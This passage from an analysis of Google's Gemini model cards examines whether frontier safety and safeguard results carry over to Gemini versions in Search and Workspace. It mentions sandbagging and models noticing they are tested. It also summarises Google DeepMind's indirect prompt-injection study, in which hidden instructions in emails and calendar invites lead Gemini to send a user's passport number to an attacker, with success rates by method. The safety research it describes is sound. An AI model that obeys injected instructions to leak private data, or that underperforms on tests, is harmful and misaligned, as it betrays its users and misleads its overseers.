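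A score also depends on how Google ran the test. Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. A model that succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100 on average would have a 53% chance of solving the challenge within 75 attempts and an 87% chance within 200. Gemini 3 Pro also had more tools, including web search. Google warns that such differences rule out a strict comparison between its models, and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the test the same. That's sensible for finding dangerous capabilities, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a difference between two versions comes from the models rather than the test setup.

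The thresholds can also change, so "below the alert threshold" doesn't always mean the same thing in two reports. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the earlier version of the framework. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and showed no significant change on a virology test, yet Google placed it below the alert threshold. Google explained that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and the change may well be an improvement.

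A model may also score too low because it recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Google found no examples of this in Gemini 3 Pro, though in some transcripts the model recognized that it was in an artificial setting. thezvi found that this awareness is much higher in Argon, with mixed evidence about how much it affects the results. If sandbagging lowers a parent model's score, a variant that reuses that score could be closer to the CCL than it appears.

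### Content safety

Google tests each new model for content safety, meaning how well it follows policies against such things as hate speech, sexually explicit content and the promotion of suicide. It publishes the change from an earlier model. In the Gemini 3 Flash model card, Google DeepMind took the frontier safety result from Pro but measured content safety on Flash itself. It reported that text safety had improved by 3.1 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Flash and image safety by 2.3, while multilingual safety was 0.1 points worse. Specialist teams also tried by hand to make Flash break the policies.

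The Gemini 3.8 Flash card shows why new measurements are useful. Multilingual safety was 5.4 points worse than in 3.7 Flash, whose frontier safety results Google considered good enough for both models. A model can gain almost no dangerous capability and still become worse at following content policies in other languages.

Borderline answers may account for most of a drop that size. Google reviewed the losses in the Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash tests by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. But the content policies also forbid instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so a decline could mean that the model refuses fewer dangerous requests in some languages. Google would need to test the safeguards to find out.

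Outsiders can't add up these changes across several cards the way they can with the invented scores above. Google keeps revising the tests and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google assessed Argon separately. The contents list of Google's safety and security report shows CCL assessments in all four risk domains and TCL assessments for CBRN and loss of control. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, Google saw "a significant step up in capability" over previous Gemini models in these domains, so it could not have successfully argued that there was no material increase in capability.

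In the summary, Google states that it couldn't rule out Argon "approaching" the cyber and biological CCLs and the stealth TCL, but not that Argon reached any CCL or TCL. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had used a stronger phrase, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", for models that might already have reached one. If Google chose its words for Argon with the same care, it considers Argon close to these levels but doesn't think it has reached them.

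A model that may be approaching the CBRN CCL could already have passed the lower TCL in that domain, but the quoted summary doesn't give a finding on this.

The stealth result shows how much can change in eleven months. The Gemini 3 Pro report included a CCL, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, worded almost the same as the current TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the abilities needed to reach that level. Anyone still relying on that result for a Gemini model in October 2026 would have needed to show that the model was much closer to Gemini 3 Pro than to Argon.

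On AI research, Google's headings report no significant end-to-end acceleration, and some automated components with humans still involved.

thezvi also objected to some of the comparisons in the report. Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently choosing whichever made Argon look better. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If Google chose its comparison models like that when deciding whether a later version had improved, it could make an increase look smaller than it was.

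### Later Gemini 4 models

Later model cards can rely much less on Argon's results than they could on Gemini 3 Pro's. A model somewhat weaker than Argon could still be close to a CCL, and if Argon is just below one, a slightly more capable later version could cross it.

By late November 2026, Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Google DeepMind's index had no card for any of them on 23 November. A short delay wouldn't be unusual, since Argon's card is dated 13 October, about two weeks after Google announced the model on 30 September. Google may also have assessed the new models without publishing the results, or published them elsewhere.

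Carbon is the hardest of the three to cover with Argon's results. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that Google considers it better than earlier models at finding security flaws, judging whether attackers could exploit them and writing fixes. In internal tests, its success rate at generating secure code was more than twice Argon's. The difference was smaller on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, where Carbon scored 71% and Argon 68%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

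These benchmarks don't measure how close a model is to the cyber CCL, and much of what they measure helps defenders. But a model that is better at finding flaws can also help attackers, and Google ran the external cyber benchmarks without guardrails, so the results reflect what the model itself can do. Carbon isn't less capable than Argon in this domain, and it would be hard to argue that its capability hasn't materially increased. Google needs new evidence to judge how close Carbon is to the cyber CCL, and Help Net Security's report that Carbon builds on Argon's safeguards doesn't provide that evidence.

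A model's place in the range is a poor guide to its capability. For example, Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* places Neon between Carbon, for the hardest projects, and Hydrogen, for fast everyday work. But Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives Neon a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and Hindustan Times had reported 59 for Carbon. Google also claims new highs for a cyber version of Neon on several tests of finding and exploiting flaws. Neon's middle position therefore wouldn't justify relying on Carbon's results, even if Google had published any. An argument from lower capability would be more plausible for Hydrogen, but Google would still have to show that Hydrogen is weaker in each risk domain than a model it had measured.

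### The products named in the cards

Model cards also have a distribution section, which is the closest they come to showing where a tested model is used. The table lists the channels Google names for six models. Carbon and Neon had no card on the index, so their entries come from launch coverage and Google's post.

| Model | Source | Channels named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Model card | Gemini app, Google Cloud and Vertex AI, AI Studio, Gemini API, AI Mode, Antigravity |
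| Gemini 3 Flash | Model card | "Distributed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro", with a reference to the Pro card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Model card | Includes AI Mode |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Model card, as summarized by thezvi | Gemini app, API, AI Studio, Antigravity, AI Mode, Gemini for business |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Hindustan Times | AI Studio, Gemini API, Antigravity, Gemini app, AI Mode |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google's launch post | Gemini API in AI Studio, Gemini for business, Antigravity, Gemini app |

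Vertex AI, AI Studio and the API are services for developers, and Antigravity is Google's coding platform. AI Mode is the only part of Search in the table. None of the lists names AI Overviews, Workspace, Chrome or Android. Gemini for business could overlap with Workspace, but the name alone doesn't show that Argon or Neon runs in Gmail or Docs.

A product's absence from a model card's list of channels doesn't prove that the product doesn't use the model. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind says the list covers channels for "the Gemini family of models, including Gemini 3 Pro". Read literally, the list is incomplete, because it omits AI Overviews, where Google had put a custom version of Gemini 2.5 six months earlier. The list may cover only the places where people can choose a model by name, or Google may have left some products out.

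A product's presence on the list doesn't prove that it runs the tested weights. AI Mode has used a custom version of Gemini 2.5, and the Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't specify whether AI Mode runs the same version as the API. Google also counts "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" among the model's safeguards, but doesn't specify which filters apply to which products on the list. The safest reading is that Google considers Gemini 3 Pro available through AI Mode, in some form and with some set of filters.

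Google does publish separate cards for some specialized models. The index has one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and others for image, audio and robotics models, including robotics models that run on the device itself. It has none for a Search, Workspace or Chrome version of Gemini, and none for Gemini Nano, the small family for phones and other devices. (Nano Banana, which does appear there, is a different model.)

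## AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search

The model cards list where people can use each tested model. Of the four products, they include only Search, and only through AI Mode. AI Mode is a separate tab for longer questions and follow-ups, while AI Overviews, the other Search feature that uses Gemini, appear automatically. More than 1.5 billion people were using AI Overviews in May 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). AI Mode passed one billion monthly users a year later, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*.

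Google has explained the search systems around the model in some detail, but it has disclosed much less about the model itself. Its disclosures about the model differ between AI Overviews and AI Mode.

### From a question to an answer

Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, published when AI Mode launched in March 2025, gives the example of a user asking how the sleep tracking features of a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat differ. Google doesn't publish the exact order in which its systems handle such a question, but its descriptions suggest roughly the following.

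Software first decides whether to generate an answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) says that overviews should appear only where they add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in their quality. Google also tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. AI Mode answers far more questions, but it shows links instead if confidence is low, or if the query suggests that the user is at risk of self-harm or wants explicit content. Google does not state how much confidence it requires or list the dangerous topics.

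The question then goes to one of several models. Reid (2025), who runs Search, announced in *Google Search with Gemini 3* that Search would send the hardest questions in both features to Gemini 3 and keep using faster models for simpler tasks. Reid didn't name the faster models or explain how the software recognizes a hard question. Subscribers can choose a model themselves in AI Mode.

In AI Mode, the model plans, searches, and revises its plan based on what it finds. For the sleep trackers, it might look up each device separately and then search for comparisons of their accuracy. These fan-out searches cover the web, Google's shopping data and its Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts about people, places and things. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Search, a more thorough option, can run hundreds of searches for one report. Google's paper describes fan-out only for AI Mode,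 so it's unclear how much of the searching the model directs in AI Overviews.

Google's ranking systems help pick the pages that support the answer, and its spam filters remove some bad pages. The model writes the answer, with links to supporting pages. SafeSearch (Google's filter for explicit content) and the general content policies for Search also apply, but Google doesn't specify whether they act on the question, the retrieved pages or the finished answer.

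So a model in Search does only part of the work, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure the rest.

### Glue on pizza

AI Overviews became available across the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. When a user asked why cheese wouldn't stick to pizza, the overview suggested adding non-toxic glue to the sauce, an idea that came from an old Reddit joke. Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice that came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

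The error probably came more from the retrieved text than from the model's training. A Gemini model answering without search results would be unlikely to suggest glue. Google's 2025 paper describes "data voids", unusual searches for which the web offers little good information. By then, Google had limited overviews on such searches and improved its detection of satire.

There was no reason to expect Google's frontier safety tests to catch the glue answer, because they measure the most a model could contribute to severe harm, and that answer was a failure at an easy task.

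Google has other tests for catching bad answers. Before launching AI Overviews, it used human quality ratings, side-by-side comparisons and adversarial testing, but the glue answer still got through, perhaps because hardly anyone asks the question that prompted it. Rare faults still affect many people because the feature has so many users. If each of 1.5 billion users saw one overview a month and one in 100,000 contained dangerous advice (an invented rate), 15,000 people would see such advice every month. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the feature "can and will make mistakes". The Nightly's review, *Google launches AI mode for search* (2025), found that AI Mode also made up some key information and missed some.

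### From "custom" models to ordinary names

Google's first descriptions suggested a model made for Search. *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) credited the new features to "a new Gemini model customized for Google Search". In March 2025 Google introduced AI Mode with a custom version of Gemini 2.0. It also brought Gemini 2.0 to AI Overviews for harder questions. Google didn't call that model "custom" in the announcement, but its paper from the same month still described the model behind AI Overviews as customized. Two months later both features got a custom version of Gemini 2.5, and Google's *Introducing AI Mode in the UK* used nearly the same words for the British launch.

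Google switched to ordinary model names in its announcements with Gemini 3, in November 2025. Reid wrote that subscribers could use "Gemini 3 Pro" in AI Mode, and that this was the first time Google had brought a Gemini model to Search on its release day.

Later changes came quickly. The table combines Google's announcements with trade press reports, mainly PPC Land's *AI Mode* and Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. An empty cell means these sources report no change.

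| Date | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Gemini model customized for Search | Not yet available |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 for harder questions in the US | Custom Gemini 2.0, as an experiment |
| May 2025 | Custom Gemini 2.5 in the US | Custom Gemini 2.5 in the US |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 planned for US subscribers' hardest questions | Gemini 3 Pro, optional for US subscribers |
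| December 2025 | | Gemini 3 Flash becomes the default |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 becomes the default worldwide | |
| 19 May 2026 | | Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes the default worldwide |
| 14 August 2026 | | Gemini 3.7 Flash, optional for subscribers, in English |
| September 2026 | | Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose model card names AI Mode |
| 13 October 2026 | | Gemini 4 Argon, optional for subscribers |
| 10 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Carbon, optional for Ultra subscribers |
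| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the "hardest questions" | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default worldwide |

Some of these entries are less precise than they look. Li's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* gives the January default for AI Overviews only as "Gemini 3", which could mean Pro or Flash. A week earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026), Google had announced Gemini 3 Pro for some complex questions from paying subscribers, which suggests that the general default was a lighter model, probably Flash. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that before the January change, a router sent only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3. Google didn't specify whether the routing would continue, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews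 Now Powered By Gemini 3*.

It's also unclear which model Hydrogen replaced as the default in AI Mode. Financial Express' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaces 3.8 Flash for free* names 3.8 Flash. Search Engine Journal found no such statement in Google's announcements, and the last change of default it had reported was to 3.5 Flash in May. Google may have changed the default during the summer without announcing it. The difference matters to anyone looking up the safety results, because Google based the frontier result for 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash.

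Google's own pages are sometimes out of date. A copy of one page stored on 28 July 2026 still named "a custom version of Gemini 2.5" as the model behind both AI Overviews and AI Mode, although AI Overviews had used Gemini 3 by default for six months and AI Mode had used 3.5 Flash for two months. A different Search page, in a copy from 24 November, is up to date. It lists Hydrogen as available in Search worldwide and describes Carbon as "our new frontier model in Search".

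Users have also lost one way to check which model they are using. In mid-November, AI Mode stopped showing the selected model at the top of the page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (2026). A Google vice president confirmed that the change was intentional but said the company was considering how to bring an indicator back.

### What Google means by "customized"

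For AI Mode, Google did more than write special instructions for the model and connect it to Search, which would have been enough to call it "customized". In both 2025 editions of its paper, Google reports using "agentic reinforcement learning (RL) in our custom training".

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rewards the better attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. "Agentic" means the tasks involve several steps, such as deciding to run another search. Google rewarded the AI Mode model for statements that were more likely to be accurate and were backed by its sources. It also encouraged the model to look up additional facts. Separately, Google was training its models to judge when a link or picture would help the user.

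This kind of training changes a model's weights, either directly or through an adapter, though Google doesn't say so explicitly. The public evidence is fairly clear that AI Mode in spring 2025 used a separately trained version of Gemini, so a frontier test of the released Gemini would have tested a different version.

The evidence that AI Overviews has separate weights is weaker. Google's paper mentions a "customized Gemini model" that works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, but doesn't describe any training. Reid's phrase "a new Gemini model" hints at separate weights, though "new model" may be loose wording in a launch post.

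The two features probably also used different models in May 2025, even though Google described both as using "a custom version of Gemini 2.5". Google says in the May edition of the paper that AI Mode uses "more advanced models" than AI Overviews. Google may have just kept that sentence from the March edition, but if it was still true, the "custom version" was at least two models.

Google hasn't said which checkpoint it started from for either feature. "Gemini 2.5" refers to a family that includes Pro and Flash models, which have different abilities, so an outsider wouldn't have known which published results to apply to AI Mode in 2025.

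None of this shows how Google builds the Search models of late 2026. Google may still do the additional training it described in 2025, since Search still needs answers that stay close to their sources. It may also no longer need to, because it now trains its general models to search and use tools. Gemini 3 Pro was available in Search on the day it was released, but that doesn't settle the question, because Google could have done any additional training before then.

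### What Google has published about the Search models

Neither edition of the paper mentions the Frontier Safety Framework. On 23 November 2026, the index of model cards listed no Search version of Gemini, and Google's announcements of the custom models contain no frontier safety statement about them. Google may well have run the required checks without publishing them, as the framework allows.

Google does disclose which model some of its other specialized models are based on. In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, which helps robots reason about physical space, Google DeepMind (2026) states that the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and refers readers to that model's card for more about its design. A similar statement about AI Mode would tell readers which safety test results to look up.

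Google could add a short entry to the parent model's existing card stating whether Search uses the same weights and, if not, what the lighter check found. This would be much less demanding than publishing a model card for every Search update.

### If Search runs the released model

If AI Mode runs the same weights as the developer interface, with its own instructions and access to Search, the capability results largely apply to it, unless Search gives the model better tools than it had in the tests. The effect of better tools would depend on the risk domain.

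Access to Search is most relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Useful technical details are scattered across many papers, and a model that runs hundreds of searches can collect and compare them much faster than a novice could. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, in which the novice could already reach the same pages through an ordinary search engine. The uplift therefore comes from the model's help in finding, understanding and combining those pages.

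In a cyber attack, search lets a model read about flaws that became public after its training. But an attacker also has to run programs against a target, see what happens and try again. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds AI Agents To Search, Redesigns Search Box At I/O* describes the coding features announced for Search as custom visual tools, simulations and small apps. Google hasn't announced a tool for attacking other computers. AI Mode therefore probably gives the model less to work with for cyber attacks than a good test would.

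What the model knows about a person could affect the risk of harmful manipulation. Users in nearly 200 countries can connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode to get more personal answers. If a model tended to manipulate people, it would have more personal information to use. This information would be much less useful to someone who wanted to manipulate others, because each user can connect only their own accounts. Such a person could still use ordinary web search to tailor a message to a particular group.

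Search access seems less important for AI research and misalignment. It helps a model find relevant papers, but the capability levels in this domain depend much more on a model's ability to work independently for long periods and evade oversight. In May 2026, Google announced search agents that continuously monitor the web in the background, which is a small step toward independent work.

Google's tests partly cover the use of tools. In the cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro had web search and 75 attempts at each challenge, while AI Mode users usually want a good answer in a few seconds. In these respects, the tests were probably more demanding than Search.

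The answer is less complete for biological and chemical weapons. The testers may use tools, but this doesn't show which tools they used in a particular test. In the contents list of Google's report on Argon, the sections on cyber attacks and manipulation each have a part on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. The section on biological and other such weapons has no separate part on elicitation, though the general part may cover it. Applying the result to Deep Search with confidence would require knowing that the testers gave the model a search tool of similar quality and let it run about as many searches.

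The tools are less of a concern for AI Overviews, because an overview is a short answer to one query and Google tries not to show one on a dangerous topic. But a follow-up question takes the user into AI Mode, which keeps the context of the overview, so the limits on AI Overviews don't protect all of Search.

### If Search runs a separately trained model

If Google still trains a separate version of Gemini for Search, it can apply the released model's test results to that version only by making one of the arguments from the model cards, either that the version is less capable than the released model or that it is not materially more capable. The training Google described in 2025 gives some idea of where the two might differ.

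Tuning a model for Search would hardly make it better at writing programs that exploit security flaws, and practice at short, well-sourced answers might even make it slightly worse. The released model's result on cyber attacks would therefore probably be a safe guide to the Search version's ability.

The risks from biological and chemical weapons are harder to judge. Google rewarded the model for retrieving additional facts and for making accurate statements that its sources support. These skills are useful in a search engine, but they would also help someone assemble reliable instructions from scattered papers. Training the model to be accurate about sleep trackers also makes it somewhat more accurate about other subjects. The gain might be too small for the general benchmarks in Google's lighter check to detect.

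The training could also make the model refuse dangerous requests less often if the reward favored complete answers and the examples included few requests that it should refuse. Google could compensate with its rules for when Search shows an AI answer. Those rules are specific to Search, so jailbreak tests on the developer interface wouldn't measure their effect.

Google could settle most of this with a modest experiment: giving the released version and the Search version the same search tools, running the automated biological and chemical tests on both, and comparing how often each refuses. If the Search version scored no higher, the released version's capability result for biology and chemistry would apply to it too. The refusal rates would show whether the Search version had kept the safeguards in the weights. The paper, Google's announcements about Search and the model card index don't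 include such a comparison.

The same reasoning applies to AI Overviews, though the training is less certain and the stakes are probably lower. Google has disclosed no training methods for the feature and has described its models as less advanced than those in AI Mode. A smaller model that writes short summaries is unlikely to be more dangerous than the strongest model Google has tested. That is a reasonable guess about a small model, but it became less useful when Google began sending the hardest questions to a strong model.

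### Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen in Search

Until autumn 2026, the uncertainty about weights had limited consequences, because a Search version could have been somewhat stronger than Gemini 3 Pro without necessarily reaching a critical capability level (CCL). The margin below a CCL is much smaller for the Gemini 4 models.

Google opened Argon to developers and to subscribers in the Gemini app and AI Mode on 13 October, after a restricted first release, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. If AI Mode runs the released model unchanged, Google's finding that Argon may be approaching the cyber and biological critical capability levels applies there too. If it runs a retrained version, a small gain in capability could be enough to reach a level that the released model hadn't.

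In either case, the safety of Argon in AI Mode depends mostly on safeguards. Paying subscribers have accounts, so Google can suspend someone who misuses the model. It can't do that as easily for AI Overviews, which haven't required signing in since March 2025. Argon's jailbreak results cover AI Mode only if the tested safeguards run there with the same settings, and listing AI Mode as a channel doesn't show that they do.

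By 12 November, Google's help page for AI Mode listed Carbon as an option with daily limits for adult Ultra subscribers and did not mention Argon, according to Search Engine Journal. Carbon may have replaced Argon in the menu, or the help page may have been incomplete. Google extended Carbon to the cheaper Pro subscription within a week of its launch.

Hydrogen has a much larger audience. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced it for Search worldwide, and it became the default in AI Mode for free and paying users. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks and multi-step work. If Hydrogen is much weaker than Argon, Google could rely on Argon's results.

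The published scores don't support that assumption. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Hydrogen scored 51, Argon 50 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31, according to Financial Express. The 20-point gap makes it very hard to draw conclusions about Hydrogen from 3.8 Flash's results. Hydrogen also scored one point higher than Argon, though that might not count as a material increase. Google would still have to measure how the two compare in biology and cyber attacks.

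Argon's safeguard results are even harder to apply to Hydrogen because Google retrained Hydrogen to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless curiosity. Financial Express reports that Hydrogen wrongly refuses fewer than 0.4% of harmless requests on medical and scientific benchmarks, which is an improvement for someone asking about two medicines. But the figure doesn't show how often Hydrogen helps with requests it should refuse, and Google needs to test refusals again after this kind of retraining.

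Even if AI Mode runs exactly the released Hydrogen model, users could find no result for it on Google DeepMind's index eleven days after it became the default. Users of AI Overviews would also need to know which model answered their question. Google has given Hydrogen the hardest questions, but it hasn't defined "hardest" or named the model that answers the rest, as Search Engine Journal noted.

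## Gemini in Gmail, Docs and the rest of Workspace

Google Workspace is Google's set of office programs, including Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Calendar. Three billion people use Gmail alone, according to *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's January 2026 launch post. Google has disclosed less about the models in these programs than about those in Search, but it has published a detailed study of prompt injection, a serious risk for an assistant that reads other people's messages and can send its own.

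### From a request to an action

*The life of a prompt* (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024) follows a request for a summary of third-quarter sales, typed into the side panel of a Google Doc. Software looks for relevant emails, presentations and documents that the user has permission to open. It passes them to a Gemini model along with the request, and the model writes the summary. When the user inserts the summary into the document, the organization's usual access and security rules apply to it.

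Google now calls the retrieval software Workspace Intelligence. It searches Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, and an administrator can switch off any of them. Even when a source is off, Gemini can read a file that the user has open or links to in the request, according to Google's Privacy Hub for administrators. For outside facts such as exchange rates, Gemini searches Google's own index of the web.

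The model needs only the messages in a mail thread to summarize it, though other people wrote many of them. Kim (2026), in *Reimagining content creation with Gemini in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive*, describes a Docs feature that can draw on far more, combining material from the user's files, mail, chats and the web into a formatted first draft. Edits that Gemini later suggests are visible only to the user until the user approves them.

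Since September 2026, users have also been able to ask Gemini in Gmail or Docs to create a file in Drive, send an email, schedule a meeting or add a reminder without leaving the program. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) says Gemini will show a preview card before it sends an email or schedules a meeting, so that the user can check and change the action. Google's examples of actions that need this confirmation don't include creating a file.

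### The models Google names

Google named the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, when it launched the side panel in Gmail and Docs (9to5Google, *Gemini 1.5 Pro-powered side panel launching in Gmail, Google Docs, and more*). Most later announcements are vaguer about the model. The table covers the main launch posts and release notes of 2026, including Google's feed of Workspace updates as of 10 August.

| Feature | Date | Model named |
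|---|---|---|
| Gmail: thread summaries, questions about the inbox, Help Me Write, AI Inbox | January 2026 | "Gemini 3", for "many of these improvements" |
| Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive: drafts, spreadsheets, slides, answers from files | March 2026 | None |
| Vids: video generation and editing | By August 2026 | Omni Flash |
| Classroom: pictures for lessons | By August 2026 | Nano Banana 2 |
| Creating files, sending mail and scheduling from any program | September 2026 | None |

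Google doesn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, a model card or a version of Gemini trained specially for Workspace in any of these announcements. People who make a video in Vids can look up Omni Flash in Google DeepMind's index of model cards, but people who ask for a summary in Docs aren't given a model name to look up.

Google is more specific about which models run in the Gemini app, a separate chat program that Workspace customers can also use. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3 Pro for Gemini app* (2025) announced Gemini 3 Pro for these customers on the day of its release, and *Gemini 3 Flash for Gemini app* (2025) did the same for Gemini 3 Flash a month later. Users choose a model from a menu in the app, so Google has to tell them what is on it, whereas Google chooses the model in the Docs side panel.

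Google tells administrators little more about which models it uses. In the Privacy Hub, last updated on 26 May 2026, it says Gemini uses "a collection of models from Google's rich repository". This suggests that different features or requests go to different models.

VentureBeat's *Google upgrades Gemini for Workspace* was more definite about the March features, crediting fast summaries to Gemini 3 Flash and harder reasoning to Gemini 3 Deep Think. That may be right, but VentureBeat gives no source, and Kim's launch post doesn't name either model. The description of Deep Think as a model for "science, research, and engineering" also sounds more like Google's general description of the model than an account of what runs in Docs.

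Google published one capability result for a Workspace product. Gemini in Sheets completed 70.48% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a public test of editing real spreadsheets, and Google called this close to the level of human experts. The score measures the whole product, including any tools Sheets gives the model, so it doesn't identify which model was used. But it shows that Google can run a capability test on a whole Workspace product, and the company could run its automated tests for dangerous capabilities the same way.

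### Privacy promises and certificates

Google's pages for Workspace customers deal mostly with data. The company promises business, education and public sector customers that it won't use their data to "train or fine-tune" the generative models behind Workspace without their permission. This promise doesn't rule out a special Workspace model, because Google could train one on invented emails or licensed documents.

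*Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* words Google's promise to all users differently, ruling out unauthorized training of the models behind "Gemini, Search, and other systems outside of Workspace". Read literally, this leaves open whether Google may train a model that serves only Workspace. The wording is probably just imprecise, and it is not evidence that such a model exists.

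Google also lists security certifications for Gemini in Workspace. They include SOC reports, in which auditors examine a company's internal controls; FedRAMP High, a US government authorization for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data; and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. These matter to a hospital or ministry deciding whether to let Gemini read its files.

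Workspace's privacy commitments and security certificates are not evidence about dangerous capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous even if Google kept every conversation confidential, respected every file permission and passed every audit. The certificates also apply to particular services rather than to models. Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for working with a collection of sources, doesn't have the SOC, ISO or FedRAMP certificates that Gemini in Workspace has.

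Strong privacy protections can make it harder to have people review conversations for misuse. Google says that humans don't review customers' data in the new Workspace features. Automated filters can still work under that promise, and administrators can check logs of how their users interact with Gemini. But if Google needed a person to read a conversation before suspending an account, it would have less freedom to do that in Workspace than in a consumer chat.

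### When a message gives the orders

A model in Gmail receives Google's system instructions, the user's request and the retrieved messages as one long text. It should follow instructions only from the first two, but current models don't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the attacker's text arrives in retrieved material such as an email.

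In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as they would be in a jailbreak. The injected command may be ordinary, such as editing a calendar event. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a model that never produces harmful content could obey such a command, because it looks like a legitimate request. Good results on jailbreak or content safety tests therefore don't show that a model is safe to give access to an inbox.

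Office work makes it harder to tell which instructions the model should follow. In Docs, a user can ask Gemini to rewrite an introduction to address a colleague's comments. The model should then act on those comments, but only as far as the user intended.

### Google's experiment

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind built simulated conversations in which the user had mentioned a secret, such as a passport number. The model had tools for reading and sending email, or for reading and changing calendar events. The user asked for a summary of the latest email or of a meeting invitation, and the retrieved text contained the attacker's instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the model made a working tool call that sent the secret to the attacker.

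For each scenario, the researchers tested an attack on 500 conversations they hadn't used to develop it. The attack text stayed the same while the secret and the earlier conversation varied, so it couldn't be tailored to either. Automated methods searched for effective attack texts, and the researchers reported the best one each method found. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of conversations against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Producing a highly successful attack could cost less than $10.

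Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with safe responses. The examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the researchers could see whether the defense extended to a tool left out of training. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number with each of the three search methods.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
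|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points after the training. With TAP, the strongest method, the rate nearly halved for email but barely changed for the calendar. The training did protect the calendar against other methods. Actor-Critic's success rate fell by the same proportion in both scenarios, and Beam Search stopped working on the calendar altogether. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so someone who saw only the email results would have badly overestimated how safe the same model was with a calendar.

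The researchers also added a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The two tests used the same weights and differed only in the text around the request. A product team might reasonably leave the warning out because it could block sharing that the user wants. For example, a user may well want Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent.

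### Old attacks and weaker models

Before searching for new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts with attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These covered five tools that weren't in the new model's defensive training. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, but the new attacks in the table show that much of this apparent improvement was illusory. The researchers write that without the new attacks, they would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model's robustness. A product team that checks its variant only against known attacks on the parent model could make the same mistake.

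The study also gives a reason not to apply Google's lower-capability argument for Gemini 3 Flash to safeguards. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. They also warn that a model that fails to carry out an attack may simply be bad at following instructions. A variant's resistance to injection therefore needs its own test, whether the variant is stronger or weaker than its parent.

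### The defenses around the model

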